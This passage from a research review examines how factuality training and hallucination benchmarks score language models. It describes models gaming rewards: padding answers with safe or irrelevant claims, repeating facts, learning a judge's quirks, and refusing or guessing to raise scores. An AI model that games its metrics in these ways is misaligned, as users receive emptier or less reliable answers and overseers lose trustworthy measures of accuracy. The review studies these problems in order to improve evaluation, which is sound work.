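| FACTORY, hard prompts | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench, hardest tier | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

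The six starting values of S average 24.1, slightly more than the published 23.5, so the gain in detail may be nearer 20% than the reported 23%. About two-fifths of the gain comes from the hard FACTORY prompts, where S more than doubled. Those prompts cover things that models often don't know, and the training gave the model no new information about them, though the model may have learned to recall more of what it already knew. But the win rate on these prompts was the lowest of the six, so some of the new claims may be general statements like those in the Wildes answer.

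The paper prints one pair of answers in full, about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The trained model corrects the original model's founding date of 26 April 1738 to 1736. It leaves out the supposed founder, John Watts, and the claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine worked there as a psychiatrist. It also replaces the original model's figure of over 170,000 emergency department visits a year with the vaguer claim that the department is one of the busiest in the city.

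The trained model adds the hospital's street address, which is useful, but it also adds filler. It says that the hospital, "like many healthcare facilities", played a critical role in the pandemic, and it gives the address and the year 1736 twice each. This repetition may have inflated S. The example shows that a fall in U can combine correction, deletion and vagueness, but one published example isn't enough to tell how common each change is.

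The trained model could also have lowered U by choosing facts that are easy to find online, even though the final evaluation ran VeriScore with different models from those used in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have people check the answers because of the cost, and that a model trained against one scoring system may learn that system's quirks.

### Rewards that allow no errors

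Chen, Asai and colleagues use a simpler reward, the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. A language model checks the whole answer for contradictions with passages from relevant web pages. The answer gets 1 if the model finds none and 0 if it finds any. The researchers argue that this is harder to exploit than a percentage, because adding safe facts to an answer that contains an error doesn't raise its score. Computing the reward is also two to four times as fast as checking each claim.

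However, an answer with no contradictions can still contain fabrications. A biography of Ellingsen with the wrong birth year would get 0. If the model corrected the year, the biography would get 1 even if the model had invented the medal, because the encyclopaedia doesn't mention a medal and so doesn't contradict the claim.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on real questions from users and evaluated it with other models as judges. They counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved evidence supported it, so the evaluation was stricter than the reward. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of supported claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). The number of unsupported claims, U, therefore fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

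These biographies contain fewer than half as many claims as before, but almost as many supported ones. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four supported ones would have remained. It could evidently tell its reliable claims from its unreliable ones to some extent, and the training made it act on this. Unlike the Meta model, it didn't make more supported claims than before, so the counts are no evidence that it corrected errors instead of deleting them.

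The answers also stayed about as good in other respects. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the length-adjusted win rate went from 54.7% to 53.9%. When the same team trained the model on VeriScore instead, the win rate fell to 42.2%. They describe that model's answers as more superficial, with high-level statements in place of useful details.

That comparison is probably not a fair test of Meta's reward. The VeriScore version apparently had no term for preference, and Meta's experiments had already shown that rewarding precision alone lowers the win rate. Under the published rules, training also stopped if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. The VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the team apparently didn't apply this rule to it in the same way.

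A binary reward can still encourage a model to write very little, because every extra claim is another chance to score 0. In one experiment, Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the trained model began writing short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, removed that penalty. Their reward is 1 if every claim in the answer has support and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for lack of detail and another 0.2 for faulty formatting.

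This is enough to encourage detail only if the model's error rate is low enough. Suppose a sparse answer has 5 claims and a rich one has 20. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected rewards are 0.75 for the sparse answer and 0.82 for the rich one. With a 2% chance, they are 0.70 and 0.67, so the sparse answer has the higher expected reward.

The published results are enough to calculate S and U before and after training for two small models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. Each test used 100 prompts.

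| Model and test | S | U |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

On biographies, where the models had been mostly wrong, training removed many unsupported claims with little or no loss of supported ones. On LongFact, where the models had already been mostly right, Qwen3-4B lost six supported claims and about two unsupported ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about three times as much harm as a true claim does good. Factual precision rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but this measure doesn't show how many supported claims were lost.

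After training, the share of Qwen3-4B's biographies that were entirely correct rose from 5% to 44%, but Wang and colleagues count refusals as correct. When they checked the answers by hand, the trained model had refused about 30% of the requests. That would mean only about one in five of the biographies it did write had no unsupported claims, which is still an improvement, but much smaller than the rise to 44%.

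### Paying the model for detail

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to stop the answers from getting shorter. One was to add a bonus when a language model judge rated the new answer as more informative than the original model's. This didn't noticeably increase the number of claims. They suspect that the original answers contained so many errors that the judge rated the shorter ones higher anyway.

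The other was a reward for the number of claims, as a fraction of the number in the original model's answer. This restored length, but accuracy was the lowest of all the versions on biographies, LongFact and FACTS Grounding, probably because the reward counts every claim, supported or not. A model can earn it by inventing claims, although even one invented claim would lose it the reward for accuracy.

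Meta's detail term counts only supported claims, and it did better on this measure. Even with λ at 0.1, U was 17.0, compared with 22.1 for the original model. But the low win rate shows that counting only supported claims doesn't stop a model from adding irrelevant ones.

Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu developed a method called KLCF, which rewards the model for stating particular facts rather than for the number of facts it states. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, extract the claims, and check them against Wikipedia. They then remove duplicates and unimportant claims from the supported ones. The rest become a checklist of facts that the model can recall at least some of the time.

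During training, a program compares each new answer with the checklist. Suppose the list for Ellingsen has ten facts, and an answer states six correctly, contradicts one and leaves out three. Its recall is 6/10 and its precision on the facts it attempts is 6/7, and padding the answer with claims that aren't on the list would raise neither score.

The list doesn't cover everything an answer might say, so a small model also rates how likely each claim is to be true. The researchers train this model on the claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, and it doesn't need to search during training. Its average rating is another part of the reward. Padding an answer with safe facts could raise this average, since those facts should get high ratings, but a separate penalty discourages long answers.

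The balance between these parts matters a great deal. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongFact, with recall measured at K = 64 and win rate measured against the untrained model.

| Reward | Factual precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| Checklist only | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truth rating only | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Both, in the chosen balance | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

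Training on the checklist alone made the model include more facts but slightly reduced its precision. Training on the truth rating alone raised precision by nearly 11 points, but the judge usually preferred the original answers. The chosen balance of the two raised recall by 16 points and precision by only 2.

With gains like these, a better score can come with more fabrications, because U must rise when S rises and precision hardly changes. Li and colleagues also trained an already instruction-tuned version of the model, and their figures are enough for a rough estimate of both counts. S is about K times recall, and U can be calculated from S and precision.

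| Benchmark | Factual precision | Estimated S | Estimated U |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWiki | 54.8% → 58.0% | 18 → 23 | 14 → 16 |
| LongFact | 78.8% → 80.8% | 26 → 44 | 7 → 10 |
| FACTORY | 38.8% → 39.8% | 12 → 19 | 19 → 28 |

LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. The estimates are approximate because they use averages and because recall at K ignores supported claims beyond K. Even so, the average answer probably contained more unsupported claims after training, although every score improved on all three benchmarks. On LongFact, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 97.6% of the time.

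On LongFact, the number of supported claims rose by more than the number of unsupported claims, so a reader who wants a thorough overview may find this a good exchange. On FACTORY, unsupported claims rose by more than supported ones. The results were better when training started from the model without instruction tuning. That model's precision on LongWiki rose from 43.5% to 55.2% with slightly higher recall, so its number of unsupported claims probably fell by about a third.

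Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't teach a model anything new, since the checklist contains only what the model already says. A fact that the model always gets wrong is never on the list. Such training can at most make the model more often state what it can recall, and guess less.

### Do the gains appear in other researchers' tests?

Experiments by another group, Chen, Asai and colleagues, partly test Meta's approach, although they used a simpler VeriScore reward and a different model. Precision on biographies rose from 23.8% to 48.3%, similar to Meta's increase from 25.9% to 47.1%. This suggests the effect on precision isn't specific to Llama or Meta's code.

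A 2026 test gave a very different result. *Only Say What You Know* proposes a rival method that teaches models to rate the reliability of their own reasoning, and it uses Meta's reward and the binary reward as baselines for five models. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the underlying model in VeriScore.

| Model | Precision: original | Precision: Meta's reward | Precision: binary reward | Recall: original | Recall: Meta's reward | Recall: binary reward |
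|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

None of the average precision scores changed by more than 2.5 points. For Qwen3-8B on biographies, the binary reward lowered precision from 30.7% to 29.6%. But Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2% for the same model and kind of prompt.

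For the Llama models, recall rose sharply while precision stayed about the same or fell. With Meta's reward, Llama 3.1 8B's F1@K, which combines the two, rose from 61.5 to 68.0. This higher factuality score must have come with more unsupported claims, because the number of supported claims grew while precision did not.

This is an imperfect replication. The researchers trained on questions from Reddit instead of the original prompts, and people who propose a new method have little incentive to make competing methods perform well. Before the main training, they also taught the Llama models to write out their reasoning. In Meta's experiment, the comparable first stage accounted for 10.9 of the 23.1 points gained. If the "original" Llama models in the table had already been through this stage, the main training had less room to improve their scores.

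The judges also differed widely. On the hard FACTORY prompts, *Only Say What You Know* reports a precision of 58.9% for Llama 3.1 8B before any factuality reward, while Meta's test gave it 22.2%. Preparatory training can explain only a little of this gap, since Meta's first stage raised precision to only 26.6%. Most of the gap probably comes from the judge and the evidence it was given. The gap is larger than any average gain from training in these papers, which fits the finding by Amatya and colleagues that changing the judge affected results more than changing the training method.

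Meta has published its training code and data, so another group could run the original recipe without guessing the settings. The most useful addition would be for people to check a sample of the model's answers from before and after training. At the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid, checking 200 answers from each version would cost about $1,600.

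## Does a model that hedges or declines fabricate less?

A model that is unsure of a detail can decline the whole request, leave the detail out, or hedge it. If asked for a biography of Marta Ellingsen, the invented botanist, it might reply that it doesn't know enough about her, leave out her year of birth, or write that she "may have been born in 1902".

The encyclopaedia gives 1904, so declining and omitting both keep a wrong year from the reader. Hedging gives the reader that year with a warning. This isn't strictly a fabrication, because the model doesn't present the year as fact, but a reader who overlooks the word "may" will still believe the wrong year. However, declining also withholds everything the model did know about Ellingsen, and omitting loses the detail even when it was right. Hedging keeps the detail and is useful if the model hedges mainly where it is likely to be wrong.

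### How to score "may have been born in 1902"

A scoring program can treat a hedged claim in three ways. It can skip the claim because it asserts nothing definite, ignore the hedge and check whether Ellingsen was born in 1902, or accept the claim because it states only a possibility. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, of which 17 are true and 3 are false, and the evidence covers all of them. The table shows the biography's factual precision if the model hedges none of the claims, six of them including the three false ones, or all of them.

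| Treatment of hedged claims | Nothing hedged | Six claims hedged | Everything hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 85% | 100% | no score |
| Ignore the hedge | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Accept them as possibilities | 85% | 100% | 100% |

Ignoring the hedge gives the model no credit for a well-placed warning, while accepting every possibility gives full marks to a model that hedges everything. Skipping hedged claims rewards well-placed hedges, but a model can also raise its precision by hedging all but its safest claims. F1@K limits this because skipped claims don't count towards S. With K at 20, hedging the six claims lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.82 because three of them were true. Two teams using the same answers and evidence could therefore disagree about whether hedging helped.

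### Why guessing pays

In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests teach models to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

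Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might rate such a reply below an answer that contains hallucinations.

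They propose putting a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If the model is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, its expected score is −0.6 points, so it should decline.

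*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same case against all-or-nothing grading, and adds that training rewards favouring long, confident answers could also encourage fabrication. Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees about factual questions, but notes that in other work, such as programming, an attempt can be useful even if it might fail. Kalai and colleagues want confidence targets in programming tests too. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a test could set the target, t, to 0 wherever a failed attempt does little harm. Broken code often does little harm because the programmer can discover the fault by running it, whereas someone given a wrong birthday has no such check.

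The argument shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from this incentive. It also applies less well to long answers, because the scores for those set thresholds of their own:

| Score | Adding a doubtful claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is |
|---|---|
| Number of supported claims (S) | above zero |
| F1@K, before S reaches K | above half the current score |
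| Factual precision | above the answer's current precision |
| Pass only if every claim is supported | never high enough |

Factual precision can therefore reward too much caution. If 90% of an answer's claims have support, adding one that is 85% likely to be right lowers the expected score, though most readers would probably want it.

### What declining does on short questions

Short questions make the effect of declining easy to see, because each response is right, wrong or a refusal. FACTS Parametric, the test of memory in the FACTS suite, has 2,104 such questions, such as one about the boiling point of triphosgene. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer. They call the share of questions a model declines its "hedging rate", although it doesn't measure expressions of doubt. In the table, wrong answers are all responses that were neither right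 nor declined, including any that the grader couldn't classify.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 77.6% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 64.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.1% | 34.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-5 gave about 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o3 and only about one fewer right answer. Yet o3 ranks higher on accuracy, the test's main measure. GPT-5 would have overtaken o3 if it had guessed on every question it declined and just over 10% of those guesses had been right. GPT-5 mini gave the fewest wrong answers of all 15 models but came 14th on accuracy.

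Declining often doesn't guarantee few errors. Claude 4 Sonnet declined nearly half the questions and still gave more wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, which rarely declined but answered far more questions correctly.

In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and score it by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This scoring is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested at launch.

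The benchmark's hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, but a reader may care more about the total number of wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 46. Fable therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. The table also includes Fable's results on the original questions and the results of two other models. The page doesn't state Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy, but its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply the figures in the table.

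| Model | Version of the test | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16 | 22 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67 | 24 | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59 | about 5 | 11% |

On the original questions, Haiku and Fable gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, though Fable's hallucination rate was almost three times as high. Fable guesses much more often when it doesn't know the answer, but it knows more of the answers. Excluding partly correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 26% of Fable's, so someone who chose the model with the lower hallucination rate would get less reliable answers.

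Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can answer many questions correctly and still decline when it should. On version 1.1, it gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong ones. By contrast, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the original test, 1%, according to the results page for the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. A model that small is unlikely to be able to answer many of the questions correctly, so it probably declined almost all of them.

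### Leaving doubtful details out of long answers

A refusal is a blunt tool for a biography, which may contain 30 claims the model knows and 10 it doesn't. *Only Say What You Know* tries to teach models to separate the two. The training data comes from about 5,000 questions posted on Reddit, in these steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning and calculates the share that have support.
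3. A program labels the step "reliable" if that share reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" if not. Steps without factual content get a third label.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. It may soften or omit whatever depends on unreliable ones, but may not add anything new.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer.

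After training, the model labels its own reasoning as it writes, without looking anything up. In a further training stage, the smaller models write answers and learn to match the probability that a larger model with the same training gives each word.

On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-5's rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The table shows how the models' own scores changed after the main training, averaged over five benchmarks, with recall measured at K.

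| Model | Factual precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% → 64.1% | 75.0% → 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% → 65.3% | 63.2% → 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

Precision rose by 7.5 to 10.6 points, while neither Meta's reward nor the binary reward changed it by more than 2.5 points in the same tests. The extra stage restored more than half of the lost recall in the two smaller Qwen models. However, VeriScore both supplied the training labels and measured the results, so the models may partly have learned which claims VeriScore tends to accept.

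The labels and the rewritten answers in the training data both matter. Training Qwen3-14B on the two together raised its combined score for precision and recall from 67.5 to 73.1. Training on the labels with the original answers raised it to only 68.0, and training on the rewritten answers without the labels raised it to 69.7.

The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, a much larger change than the fall in recall suggests. Some of the missing text may have contained no factual claims. Answers can also lose supported claims without losing recall, because K is the median number of supported claims and about half of the answers already reach it. Still, shorter answers with a smaller share of unsupported claims almost certainly contain fewer unsupported claims in total.

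GPT-5's instructions allowed it to soften doubtful statements, and VeriScore skips hedged statements, so some of the gain in precision could come from hedging. But the answers became shorter, which suggests that omission was much more common than hedging, since adding "may have" makes a sentence longer.

The paper also tested training that encourages full refusal. Qwen3-8B's precision fell from 60.2% to 32.5%, although a refusal contains no false claims. This is probably because a refused answer counts as zero. FActScore and Vectara's leaderboard would have left the refusals out, and the test by Wang and colleagues would have counted them as correct, so the same behaviour could score very badly or very well depending on the benchmark.

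Much also depends on the threshold for calling a step reliable. Values of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best scores, so a step can count as reliable when only 40% of its claims have support. GPT-5's instructions then tell it to treat that step as fully correct and not to hedge. The paper shows that the best threshold is h/(1 + h) if a false claim does h times as much harm as a true one does good. A threshold of 0.4 is therefore best when a false claim does only two-thirds as much harm as a true one does good. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the best threshold is 0.9.

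Caution also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. On biographies, the training raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 39.9 to 49.7, while giving retrieved documents to the model without this training raised it to 84.4.

### Telling useful hedges from blanket ones

Hedging reports uncertainty accurately if the claims a model hedges are wrong more often than the ones it states plainly. If both kinds are wrong equally often, the hedges are only a style and tell the reader nothing. Researchers can test this by removing the hedges, checking every claim against the evidence, and comparing the two groups. Here are two invented models that each make 100 claims, 75 of them true, and hedge 40:

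| | Plain claims that are true | Hedged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Useful hedging | 57 of 60 (95%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Blanket hedging | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

Readers can rely on the first model's plain statements and look up only the rest, whereas they would have to look up everything the second model says. A third model might hedge claims that are nearly always true, which would make it harder to use but no safer. When a model states probabilities, a stricter test is to check whether, for example, about 70% of the claims it calls 70% likely are true.

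Researchers can make the same comparison for omissions by looking at the claims that disappear after training. Qwen3-8B did well by this standard. After Chen, Asai and colleagues trained it with the binary reward, its biographies contained fewer claims, and unsupported claims made up almost all of the net reduction.

Kalai and colleagues suggest another test, which they call behavioural calibration. Researchers ask a model the same questions at several confidence targets, such as 50%, 75% and 90%. If the model can judge its own knowledge, it should decline more often as the target rises, and more than 90% of its answers at the 90% target should be right. A model that declines out of habit would do so about as often at every target. For a biography, researchers could tell the model to leave out anything it is less than 90% sure of, vary that threshold, and count S and U at each setting.

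## Do gains on one benchmark carry over to others?

If training makes a model fabricate less in general, it should also make fewer errors on tests that played no part in its training. Outsiders can't check this directly for models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, because the developers don't disclose which prompts and judges they trained against. But they can check whether a model that improves on one test also improves on others.

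### What developers report

OpenAI says that reducing hallucinations was one of its aims in training GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety and reliability, includes results on LongFact prompts and FActScore's requests for biographies. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, judged the answers. It listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt, then looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The error rate is measured as a share of claims.

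OpenAI tested the models both with and without web browsing, while the judge could always browse. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 0.7% on LongFact's questions about concepts, 0.8% on those about objects such as people and places, and 1.0% on biographies, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without browsing, the rates were 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7%, according to the companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. In both settings, the model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3.

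Part of that improvement only reversed an earlier rise in errors. Without browsing, o3's error rate on objects was 7.9%, but the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, had a rate of 1.1%. That is slightly lower than GPT-5's 1.4%, as a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* points out. On biographies, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, with an error rate of 3.7% compared to 5.6%.

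The next table compares o3 with GPT-5 on four of OpenAI's tests and on three parts of Google's FACTS suite, which Cheng and colleagues ran.

| Test | What counts as a failure | o3 | GPT-5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, no browsing | incorrect claim | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |
| LongFact objects, no browsing | incorrect claim | 7.9% | 1.4% | 82% |
| ChatGPT conversations, with browsing | incorrect claim | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
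| FACTS Grounding | response that fails | 63.8% | 30.4% | 52% |
| FACTS Parametric | wrong answer | 41.1% | 31.0% | 25% |
| SimpleQA, no browsing | wrong answer | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| FACTS Search | question not answered correctly | 25.2% | 22.3% | 12% |

All seven rates fell, so some of the gain carried over, even to a competitor's tests. GPT-5 is one of the two judges in FACTS Grounding, and the judges in version 1 favoured their own responses by about three points, but a drop of 33 points is far larger than that.

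The reductions are much larger for long answers than for short questions. GPT-5 answered 55% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and o3 54%, so GPT-5's knowledge was apparently hardly any greater. A model can choose which facts to include in a long answer, whereas it can only answer or decline a short question. Most of the gain on long answers therefore probably came from GPT-5 being more selective or careful about what it stated.

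The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking didn't come simply from writing much less, at least in ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's figures imply that incorrect claims per response fell from about 1.1 to 0.3, while correct claims fell by only 0.5. The trade-off was worse for gpt-5-main, which doesn't reason before answering. It made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims per response than GPT-4o, but also 0.9 fewer correct ones.

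OpenAI's later figures aren't comparable with its earlier ones. In the system card for GPT-5.2, as reported in AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, 1.1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims are incorrect and 7.3% of its responses have a major error, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in August 2025. The first rate fell by about three quarters while the second rose by about half, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the judge or some other part of the test.

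Comparisons within the newer test are more useful. GPT-5.2 Thinking did best, with 0.8% of claims wrong, followed by GPT-5 and then GPT-5.1 Thinking, with 1.5%. The three models rank in the same order on FACTS Grounding, although the settings may have differed.

Some announcements give only a relative change. The website Signal and Syntax reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. That could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, a difference that would matter to someone asking about a medicine.

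According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked the model factual questions without web search and subtracted the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. On 100Q-Hard, an internal set, the model was right on 60.1% of the questions and unsure on 12.9%, leaving about 27% wrong and a net score of 33. This measures recall and willingness to decline, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's error rates for long answers. Google has its own FACTS suite, so the three companies' results are difficult to compare without tests run by someone else.

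### A harder test with citations

One such test is *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

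For the first three subjects, the judge searches the web and reads the full text of relevant pages and PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cites the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of these subjects and checked up to five claims per response. A programming response fails as a whole if it contains an invented package, import or function call. The average therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

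| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
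| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

GPT-5-thinking's average of 64.8% is far higher than the 1.4% it got on LongFact objects without browsing, but it can include true claims, because a claim fails if the model cites a source that doesn't contain it. The questions are also more specialised than LongFact's, and a model that has to cite sources from memory has one more chance to make something up. The *Nature* article describes the same weakness in literature reviews, where GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access. That was half GPT-4o's rate, although GPT-4o did slightly better on LongFact.

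Web search greatly reduced false references but was less effective at keeping claims within what the sources supported. These are the failure rates on research questions:

| Model | False references: no search → search | Unsupported content: no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

GPT-5.2 had a lower hallucination rate than Claude without search, but Claude's was lower with it. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude's lower rate with search may therefore be partly due to citing sources that are easier to read and check. Search made little difference to GPT-5.2's rate in law, and Claude's rate in programming was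 slightly higher with it.

Errors can also persist through a conversation. Across the tests, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first response appeared again later. The hallucination rate rose in later turns in law but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up programming questions narrowed the task.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models which reason more write longer answers and so run a greater risk of error. Their results for law don't show a clear penalty for length:

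| Model and reasoning effort | Different references cited | Hallucination rate per claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 647 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 798 | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 882 | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 920 | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 734 | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 895 | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,073 | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2 had its lowest hallucination rate when it cited the most references, and Claude's rate hardly changed. More reasoning may have made the models more careful as it made their answers longer, which would hide any effect of length. The published claim counts can't separate these effects, because at most five claims were checked per response, which caps the count at 1,500 for each setting.

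This sampling also gives similar weight to answers from models that write a lot and models that write little. Fan and colleagues argue that it keeps the comparison between them fair, but the rate, like factual precision, still favours a model that makes only a few safe claims.

### Where the rankings agree

Five models appear in both HalluHard and the FACTS suite. Higher scores are better on FACTS, and lower rates are better on HalluHard. The model settings don't match exactly, since the FACTS results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 use its thinking mode, and the HalluHard result for GPT-5 comes from gpt-5-thinking.

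| Model | FACTS Grounding | FACTS Parametric (memory) | FACTS Search | HalluHard without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 75.9% |

GPT-5 mini comes last in every column, but the order of the other four models varies. Gemini 3 Pro answers two and a half times as many memory questions correctly as Claude Opus 4.5, yet their HalluHard rates are less than two points apart.

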